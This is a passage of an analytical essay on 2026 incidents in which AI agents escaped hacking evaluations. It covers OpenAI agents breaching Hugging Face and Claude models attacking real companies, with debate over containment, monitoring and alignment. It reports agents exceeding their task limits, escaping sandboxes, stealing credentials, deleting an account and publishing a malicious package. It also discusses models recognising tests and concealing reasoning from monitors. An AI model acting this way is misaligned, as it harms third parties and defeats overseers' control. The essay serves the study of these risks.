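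So OpenAI knew about the general danger, and by the end of June it also had specific signs of it. In its defence, not everyone in the field took the risk of escape so seriously. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist whose group published work on stronger sandboxes in 2025, recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that some people dismissed such work as guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality." That might excuse the design of the environment in the spring, but it is a much weaker excuse for restarting the tests in July.

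A company is probably still legally responsible when its software acts unexpectedly. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko told The Register, according to The Next Web, that a company whose AI-powered security test goes wrong is fully liable, even if another firm made the model. OpenAI both made the models and ran the test.

### Are the disclosures advertising?

Some security people suspect that AI companies publicise these incidents because the incidents make their products look powerful. OpenAI's first statement mentioned the "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" of its unreleased model, and Gkoutzis remarked that this warning conveniently served as an advertisement. SANS Internet Storm Center advised defenders to treat the disclosure as marketing until an independent source corroborated it.

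Mickens describes a "healthy minority" of security researchers who are skeptical of such announcements. The most cynical among them suspect that models had escaped before without the public hearing about it. They think the companies are going public now to prepare for declaring that they have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. Mickens thinks the announcements may be a humblebrag, but also commends the companies for publishing at all.

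Hugging Face and the outside investigators who read the agents' transcripts have provided most of the corroboration that SANS Internet Storm Center asked for. OpenAI's August report also includes many details that a company would not publish as marketing, such as the alarm that its staff did not act on.

The suspicion is stronger when applied to OpenAI's description of the event. The report describes the agents as having beaten "hardened production environments." Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University spoke of poorly configured environments and a front door left open when discussing the outside accounts that the agents had used along the way. OpenAI concluded at Black Hat that automated defence has to catch up with what its technology can do, and automated defence is something an AI company can sell. The critics have a commercial interest too, since SentinelOne, Trail of Bits and ESET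 all sell the kind of work that they say was missing.

### Attackers that do not sleep

Hall raises the main objection to the security view, which is that people developed these practices against human attackers, who eventually have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, asks what happens when 10,000 agents coordinate. She told Hall that "at a certain point," a motivated and smart collective "will figure out a way."

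The incident gives this some support. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that hundreds of separate agents had joined forces. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or one agent with several helpers. The SANS Institute, where Lee is chief AI officer, notes that the attacker didn't pause between phases, kept going after failures, and left evidence that it had partly invented. Most response plans implicitly assume the opposite. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell scattered pieces of test code from real malicious software.

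Defences that rely on attackers giving up are weak against persistent AI agents, because repeated attempts can make a break-in likely even when each one will probably fail. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of finding a way in, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000, somebody who gives up after 200 attempts gets in about 2 percent of the time. The agents at Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. At the same odds, 17,600 attempts would produce at least one success about 83 percent of the time. Real agents should do better still, because they learn from failures and share what they find.

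Security professionals can make two replies. First, some safeguards remove a route altogether, so it stays closed however many agents try it. This is the argument for an air gap over a well-guarded connection. Second, repeated attempts make an attacker easier to detect. If each action has even a small chance of tripping an alarm, an attacker who takes 17,600 actions is almost certain to trip one. Ryan called the agents "insanely noisy" and thought a quieter human attacker would have been much harder to catch.

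Dan Guido of Trail of Bits said that the hard part may now be "pulling the real attack out of the noise." In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Andrew Rubin, chief executive of the security company Illumio, says that organisations no longer have time to detect, investigate and respond before the damage is done. At OpenAI, however, the first clear alarm came two weeks before the attack. Hugging Face had only hours, but its AI tools connected the signals and later completed in hours an analysis that usually takes days. Automation can presumably speed up the shutdown too. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, told Axios that any organisation should be able to say whether it can spot an AI operating inside its network and shut it down quickly.

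The security view therefore still holds for this incident despite Aggarwal's objection, with some changes. Least privilege and separate networks matter more against tireless attackers, and plans that depend on someone reading the logs after the weekend need replacing. OpenAI largely agrees, writing that agents do not "rewrite the rules of security intrusions" but do call for stricter and overlapping controls.

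Among the new controls, OpenAI singles out a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought for signs of deception, cheating and other misalignment. This is not an ordinary cybersecurity safeguard. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

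## The AI safety view: the models' aims are the problem

Many AI safety researchers think the agents were more seriously at fault than the network. The agents attacked Hugging Face even though many of them noted that this went beyond the task. A monitor for deception and cheating, like OpenAI's new one, would be pointless if only the network were at fault. Better containment would probably have stopped the agents in July, but these researchers expect later models to have the same disposition and to be far better at getting out. In his Time essay *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio called the incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI.

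### The argument in steps

Safety researchers put the argument in different ways, but most would accept something like this:

1. Developers train models by rewarding success at tasks.
2. Models come to pursue success past the limits that people have set.
3. Models' abilities grow faster than anyone's means of checking how the models will behave.
4. Containment then has to hold every time, against an adversary that keeps improving.
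5. So safety has to come from what the model is trying to do.

The claim about training is the least controversial. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. When a shortcut scores as well as honest work, training can reinforce the shortcut. When a task is impossible, only a shortcut can score, as with the spreadsheet task that OpenAI accidentally made impossible in May.

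In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander applies this to the hacking test behind the July attack. A target program may have several usable flaws, and an agent that exploits an unintended one can fail the test. Alexander considers this fairly harmless in a test, but he worries that training tasks have similar faults and are teaching models that hacking succeeds where honesty fails. On this account, the agents disobeyed OpenAI's instructions by doing what its training had rewarded. This is an inference, because METR's investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI hasn't shown how often its training tasks rewarded breaking out.

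The incidents are direct evidence that models can break the limits set for them in order to succeed. It is less clear what they show about alignment training, which teaches a model to respect people's intentions. Some of Buck Shlegeris's colleagues cite the attack as proof that current techniques don't work, but Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, thinks this argument is invalid. In a post reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, he says he suspects OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, and he worries that the safety community will look foolish if it overclaims.

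His caution applies mainly to the research prototype that most of the agents ran on. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had presumably been through alignment training. So the break-in shows that a capable model can behave this way. Finding out how often a carefully trained model would do so requires controlled experiments on reward-seeking.

### Checking what a model will do

Developers can test a model only in the situations they think to set up. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* wrote that testers can find out whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a model's ability to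 recognise tests used to be science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs."

Several other signs suggest that checking is falling behind. By August, METR could not evaluate models' ability to work alone for more than about 13 hours, according to the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whose comments appear in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported concern that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. METR's investigators also had to rely on one of the models involved in the attack to read most of the transcripts.

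Monitoring a model's reasoning also has a weakness. A developer who sees a model planning to cheat may want to penalise such thoughts in training, but Beth Barnes of METR warns that this risks teaching the model to conceal them. She credits OpenAI for holding back. A developer who holds back can keep monitoring the model's reasoning, but has to tolerate a model that openly plans to cheat until the developer finds another fix.

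This evidence supports the claim that there was a gap in the summer of 2026, but not necessarily that the gap will keep growing. OpenAI's monitor would have caught the July attack early if the company had been running it. The prediction that the gap will grow depends mostly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks this has already begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that recursive self-improvement is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, and that it could make AI systems advance faster than people can learn to understand and control them.

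### Why containment might not be enough

An improving adversary can make containment much more likely to fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose the containment around a developer's agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in its first month. If that monthly chance stays the same, the probability of at least one failure in two years is about 2 percent. If the agents improve but the containment doesn't, so that the monthly chance doubles every three months, the probability is about 55 percent.

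A security engineer could fairly object that defenders can use AI to improve containment too. The argument therefore holds only if the agents improve faster than the defences. The July escape is some evidence that they do, since the agents got out through a flaw the defenders hadn't known about. But OpenAI had left its package store connected to the internet, so the agents weren't facing the best containment available.

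An air gap is much stronger, but it is more practical for a test than for a product, because people pay for agents that can read their email, change their code and use their accounts. Each of these permissions deliberately weakens the containment, and what the agent does with it depends on the agent's aims. This is probably the best reason to think alignment matters even to a company with excellent security.

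Containment has to hold every time only if a single failure can be disastrous. The July failure was not disastrous, and some people concluded from it that rogue AI is a manageable nuisance. Alexander replies that a town can learn little about a hurricane from its first light rain. He argues that once people know AI agents will hack things, they should judge the danger by what hacking can do and how fast AI is improving.

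Amodei likewise argues that a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage even if it were no more misaligned than OpenAI's. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could take over the internet. This is still a forecast, and no incident in 2026 involved agents that people could not eventually stop.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about AI for many years, makes the most extreme version of the argument. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress will not stop at human level. In the board game Go, for example, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. They expect the same to happen generally and lead to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at everything, including science and war. They think such a system would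 very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

The incidents are some evidence for the claim about goals, since the agents pursued an aim for days despite many failures. They are much weaker evidence that AI will become superhuman at everything, or that it would then kill people, since the agents in the attack were trying to pass a test.

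### Coxon, Hubinger and the others

Coxon brought the argument to a much larger audience on 8 September 2026, when he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within days.

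According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate against the pressure they face, though not fake. In his account, researchers see the danger but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thinks that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

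Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and told Axios he hadn't seen it compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. But he expects that racing will eventually force companies to skip steps. So he isn't really a witness to wrongdoing, although people have called him a whistleblower. He does seem sincere. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns OpenAI shares.

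Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly backed him in the post that estimated a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. That statement is arguably more useful than the extinction estimate, because it describes the current state of work that Hubinger runs. If safety depends on a model's aims, and nobody knows how to ensure that a superintelligence has safe ones, then the argument supports slowing down rather than a technical fix.

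Others give higher numbers. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. In November, Shlegeris wrote that there was maybe a 20 percent chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally, in a post quoted by wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. That estimate covers wars and released bioweapons as well as extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic gives a 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse, with no date.

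They also disagree about how much they learned from the break-ins. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought before July that it was too early to force anyone to slow down. He now thinks OpenAI in particular may need to stop and fix severe misalignment. Alexander thinks the attack was so predictable that he struggles to understand why it shook OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe the episode in grander terms than most. They borrow a description of the agents' successive message boards as secret AI "civilizations" that people wiped out and that then started again. The essay marks a year since the book of the same name by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also belongs to MIRI.

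Some blame OpenAI in particular. Fiora Starlight, one of the commentators in Alexander's collection, thinks OpenAI tends to reward surface behaviour and gives too little attention to the values underneath, and that Anthropic does better. Alexander says more people in the community think the leading companies are about equally reckless and OpenAI was unlucky to be first.

Soares and Mowshowitz's disagreement over security measures matters most for the dispute with cybersecurity experts. Soares thinks such measures are futile once AI is rapidly improving itself, and he dislikes people mentioning them because it makes the problem seem solvable with normal techniques. Mowshowitz thinks they are necessary but insufficient. A security professional could work with Mowshowitz on building a better sandbox, but it is harder to see what help Soares would want from security professionals, apart from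 enforcing a halt.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI first described its part in the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers say this is needed because competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

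The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison. The signers were unusually senior and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By one early count, the signers made up only about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

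The signers wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Many have only a mild slowdown in mind. Dean Ball of OpenAI expects a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Soares would have preferred a letter about the option to stop. Mowshowitz agrees with him on the substance, but thinks too many people would have refused to sign a letter that used the word "stop".

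Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, doesn't think the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the danger is now so great that it is irrational for a company to continue even if its rivals do, and that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Alexander disagrees, estimating that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10 percent because its researchers and computing power would go elsewhere. He also thinks the field would lose a careful company's influence. He would rather have companies publicly commit to slowing down if everyone else does. Mowshowitz holds a similar view to Alexander's but says he has become much less sure.

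### Amodei's three-part plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed, recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them. By pacing he doesn't mean an end to training. He means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. The steps need not happen strictly in order:

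1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
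3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that anyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies. The commitment makes a later agreement to slow down more credible, since rivals have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check, but it does not itself require Anthropic to slow down. It also addresses a weakness of METR's investigation, which depended on OpenAI to hand over data. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the evaluators had started work by November. He now also wants legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

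Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn more from studying them, and he believes even an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk.

He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Coxon goes further, saying that preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*. MIRI would go further still. All of them accept some version of the argument about models' aims, but that argument doesn't determine how much time alignment needs or whether time alone is enough.

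### Can anyone check the numbers?

A security researcher can prove that a server is vulnerable by breaking into it while the owner watches, but nobody can demonstrate a 10 percent chance of extinction that way. The Next Web points out that subjective probabilities about unprecedented events are not measurements, and that some serious researchers put the figure at effectively zero. Thomas describes his own 40 percent as "very approximate vibes." Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon gave no proof and no specific examples that regulators could act on. The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that a belief can spread simply because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

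Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose someone thinks Shlegeris's estimate of 20 percent and a sceptic's estimate of zero are equally likely to be right. If the year passes without disaster, that person should lower the probability that Shlegeris is right only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If there is a disaster, the information will come too late to be much use.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends the practice. He calls his own probabilities guesses, but thinks it is useful to write them down, make them consistent with one another and adjust them as evidence arrives. He adjusted his after the July letter, which made him more hopeful. People who don't write down probabilities are usually still relying on a guess. A company that trains a more capable model, for example, has judged the risk to be acceptable, and it can't prove that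 judgment any more than Hubinger can prove his 10 percent.

Security claims are also harder to check than they look. A working attack proves that a system has a vulnerability, but testing can't show that it has no others. The claim that good containment will hold against next year's models is a forecast too.

The decision may not require an exact figure. If Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the chance of AI killing everyone would still be 1 percent, or about 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of delay. This argument will not persuade a critic who puts the chance at practically zero, because the expected death toll depends on the disputed probability.

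Soares thinks the dispute is itself a reason to stop. He says some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others put it above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He is probably right about the bridge, but engineers can point to cracks in it and to a long record of bridge collapses. The closest equivalent to a crack in AI so far is a break-in that many security professionals attribute to a badly configured network.

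## The middle view: both failures are real

Two Princeton computer scientists, professor Arvind Narayanan and doctoral candidate Sayash Kapoor, hold roughly the view that OpenAI left serious gaps in its network and that later agents could escape even from much better networks. On 14 September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they offered what they called a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They think both have made important points and that the polarisation between them is counterproductive.

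The framework in the title dates from April 2025, when the two wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool people can keep control of, rather than something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They thought keeping control would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

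Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. They now propose a different middle ground, between two interpretations of the same break-ins, while keeping their framework.

### What they accept from each side

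Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They also agree that the incidents are mainly a security story. (They count the May attack on RubyGems among them, linking to a Reuters report of 11 September that attributes it to OpenAI's agents, but their argument doesn't depend on it.)

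They disagree with anyone who concludes that the problem is solved. They think controlling AI agents takes more than applying 30-year-old security methods to a new domain, and that the known methods will stop being enough as agents improve. James Mickens of Harvard gives this view some support from inside the profession. He told the Harvard Gazette that his group's work on stronger sandboxes covers new kinds of hardware as well as software. The new hardware would be unnecessary if companies could already buy a good enough sandbox.

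People who hold the middle view agree with the safety community that preventing loss-of-control incidents is urgent and needs both technical work and new policy. They also credit safety advocates with keeping pressure on AI companies. But they don't accept that better alignment is the main remedy.

Some organisations already combine the two approaches. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on security threats, looked for behaviours that safety researchers worry about, such as deception and scheming. Its paper *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the incidents it examined at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

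### Why they would spend on control first

Kapoor and Narayanan use "AI control" to mean the security of AI agents, which includes containing agents, monitoring them, auditing what they have done and stopping them when something goes wrong. They think an extra dollar spent on control is likely to achieve more than an extra dollar spent on alignment, because companies already had useful control techniques and were neglecting them.

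A simple model shows what this claim depends on. An agent causes harm if it tries to exceed its limits and the controls then fail:

P(harm) = P(agent tries) × P(controls fail when it tries)

Suppose agents try something harmful in 20 percent of risky tests and the controls fail half the time. The chance of harm is then 10 percent per test. If a known safeguard cuts the controls' failure rate from 50 percent to 5 percent, the chance of harm falls to 1 percent. To get the same result from alignment alone, the developer would have to cut the share of tests in which agents try from 20 percent to 2 percent. In July, OpenAI could have disconnected its hacking test from the internet with a delay of days or weeks. Nobody has shown a comparably quick way to make agents a tenth as likely to try.

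But the claim is about the next dollar spent, so it may stop being true once a company has adopted the cheap safeguards. Further progress on control then needs research too. The two probabilities also aren't independent. An agent that is trying to escape will look for gaps in the safeguards, and a more capable one will find more of them, so the failure rate can rise even if the company changes nothing.

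In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan gave another reason for not relying on alignment. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Someone who asks it to find flaws in a program may own the program or be planning to attack it. The model could judge better if it had extensive access to the user's personal information, but that would violate least privilege and create new ways for the data to leak. Kapoor and Narayanan aren't against alignment, and think it has reduced some harms.

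This argument works well for people who misuse models, but less well for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, many of which had enough context to identify their actions as wrong.

### Specific risks instead of "rogue AI"

Kapoor and Narayanan think many safety researchers treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because they assume that the list of things it might do is endless. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify particular dangers and build defences against each. They consider hacking the urgent one because agents can do it autonomously. An agent can scan a server, attack it and check whether the attack worked entirely by computer, whereas making a biological weapon also requires somebody to handle materials. They would also invest in defences against biological and military risks.

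This approach has the advantage that many defences work whoever or whatever poses the threat. A company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences without knowing whether a terrorist, a careless student or a misaligned AI agent placed the order.

Some people in the safety community also find it useful to be more specific. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes between breaking into other systems, breaking out of containment, full escape and infiltration by an insider. Agents have done only the first two so far. Sourbut warns that without such distinctions people may overreact in some ways and underreact in others. But he doesn't think the danger is exaggerated, and says he and others had foreseen this for years.

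Dangers that nobody has listed are the harder problem. The journalist Derek Thompson raised this problem in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), which responded to the 2025 essay and discussed whether AI really is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepted their case that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thought its risks were abnormal because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not expect. He concluded that governments might have to take extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

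Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that such measures have serious drawbacks. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though they depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. They therefore prefer resilience, with many defences spread across society, to a single barrier that fails everywhere once somebody gets past it.

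That is a better reply to Thompson's remedy than to his worry, because people can't build a specific defence against a danger they haven't thought of. Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply to the worry is probably their continuity hypothesis, which here means that dangerous behaviour should appear in mild forms before it becomes disastrous. They think the summer's events support it, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

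The summer's events offer only partial support. Agents that hid their tracks well would not appear in the evidence, and even clumsy ones can go unnoticed. The agents' posts on the German wiki were public for months before outside researchers found them. An early warning gives people time only if they act on it, and OpenAI largely failed to do so before July.

### What they propose

Their proposals cover research, tools, the way companies run themselves, and the law. The OpenAI case provides examples of why each might be needed.

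They want research into better ways to control increasingly capable agents, which will presumably find more unknown flaws like the one in OpenAI's package store.

They also want people to turn existing research into tools that companies can easily use. OpenAI, for example, had a monitor for signs of cheating and deception, but it was not watching the agents in July.

Organisational changes are supposed to ensure that companies use the tools they have. Before the break-in, OpenAI had virtual machines but didn't always require their use, and it had an alarm that didn't lead staff to stop the test. Better technology would not have fixed either failure.

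Kapoor and Narayanan see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier," a phrase they borrow from Amodei. A company that has to investigate an alarm before it resumes testing will move more slowly, at least some of the time. But that slowdown is a by-product of taking care. The standards don't limit how capable a model may become, so they would not satisfy people who think nobody should build superintelligence yet.

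Finally, they want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Hugging Face faced a large clean-up because of a test it had no part in, and a developer that expects to pay for such damage has a reason to prevent it. The incentive is weaker for an incident inside the developer's own network, such as the one on 19 July, because no outside victim can sue. It is also weak for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than the company is worth.

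### What they say they got wrong

Kapoor and Narayanan list three mistakes in their 2025 essay. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, before many people use them. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how fast it could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

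The mistake about testing matters because much of their optimism depends on new technology spreading slowly. Businesses need years to build products and change how they work, which gives everyone else time to adapt. That reasoning holds for jobs, but most of the agents at Hugging Face ran on an unreleased prototype, so the new ability caused harm before slow adoption could give anyone time to adapt.

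Kapoor and Narayanan's overconfidence about companies does more damage to their original position. The claim that people could control AI without drastic policies assumed that someone would do so. They have responded reasonably by asking for standards and liability, but their forecast now depends on governments as well as engineers. They call themselves "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI, given the right investments and policies.

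The mistake about hacking also supports Thompson's argument. Two careful researchers who favour planning for specific risks misjudged how soon one of the best-known risks would arrive, and they could make the same mistake about the next one.

### Can control work against a capable enough agent?

Safety researchers had rejected part of this position before the break-ins. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputed six claims in the 2025 essay, including that control without alignment is enough to mitigate the risk. The September essay makes the more modest claim that alignment alone is not enough and that extra money will do more if spent on control. Someone could accept this and still think control will eventually fail.

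In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks that restricting what an AI can do has a part in preventing rogue behaviour. He sees the central challenge as superhuman strategies, meaning ways of gaining power that people could not have come up with. Engineers find it hard to block strategies they can't imagine. Even disconnecting an AI from outside networks is not a perfect answer, since Sourbut notes that attackers have sometimes breached air-gapped systems through ingenuity or with help.

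Nothing the agents did in July was superhuman in this sense, since human hackers also find unknown flaws and use stolen passwords. So the incident is weak evidence either way about whether control works against a superior mind.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's call for more research better than it fits their optimism.

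Another objection, not taken from a published reply, is about timing. Suppose that good controls will hold for five years and that alignment research needs ten. If companies spend each dollar where it helps most today, they will fund control until it fails, when alignment research will still be at least five years from finished. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that control gives alignment researchers more time, but this helps only if someone funds their work in the meantime.

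### Is "AI control" just security under another name?

Security practitioners could object from the opposite direction that Kapoor and Narayanan have renamed work the profession already does. No practitioner seems to have made this complaint about the September essay in print, but some have said similar things about AI in general. *Inheriting the Receipts*, a guide to governing AI tools from the security consultancy TrustedSec, advises companies to treat agents as one more user of their accounts, data and code. It says existing controls don't need reinventing and "just need to be rescoped."

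Security practitioners have also been adapting their own rules. At the Black Hat conference in August, Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity said that people in his field now talk about "least agency" instead of least privilege, according to SC Media's *Black Hat*. The idea is to limit what an agent may do on its own initiative as well as what it can reach. On the safety side, Redwood Research popularized the term "AI control." A practitioner might reasonably worry that companies will treat control as a new science and hire machine learning researchers to rediscover network segmentation, which their own security staff already understand.

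Still, some of the work is new. McDaniel, another speaker at Black Hat, dismissed AI models as "bits of math" and objected to treating them like people, but he also wanted systems to ask an agent, "what are you trying to do?" A password check doesn't answer that question, and alignment researchers have found over years of work that it is hard to answer. One way to try is to read a model's reasoning, but Beth Barnes described how penalising bad thoughts may teach a model to conceal them, a problem with no close equivalent in ordinary security logs.

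Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that very basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the incident, and that talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with her about the July incident, and their liability rule would remove that excuse, since a company would have to pay whether or not its agents had acted on their own. But the company would still not know whether the same basic practices will contain its next model.

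## Was the cause poor containment or misaligned models?

Kapoor and Narayanan think both failures are real, but that leaves open how much each one mattered. One way to find out is to ask whether a well-aligned model would have stopped in a badly built test, and whether a well-built test would have contained a misaligned model.

| | Well-aligned model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-built test** | No break-in | No break-in, unless the model finds a flaw that nobody knew about |
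| **Badly built test** | The model stops once it sees that it has left the test, but may do harm by honest mistake before then | Break-in likely |

The two bottom cells are hard to tell apart. A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise can do the same damage as one that doesn't care. Anthropic's incidents are the best evidence on this, because the company first leaned towards explaining them as honest mistakes, then changed its mind six weeks later after running experiments.

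### The incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the three incidents it found. A fourth turned up in August among transcripts the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

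In all four incidents, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise built by an outside company, Irregular. As in OpenAI's test, the model had to retrieve a flag. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its fictional target, so it looked further and found a real company with nearly the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company. It took credentials and user data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.
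- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it instead, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It scanned the surrounding network, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised the company as real.
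- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. After more failed attempts to quit, it broke into a third party's machine and read somebody's personal information.

None of these models had to break out of anything, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to break out. Anthropic had switched off its filters against hacking, but the models in the three incidents it disclosed in July had been through their usual safety training. Buck Shlegeris's caution that some models in the OpenAI case may have had no alignment training therefore doesn't apply to these three incidents.

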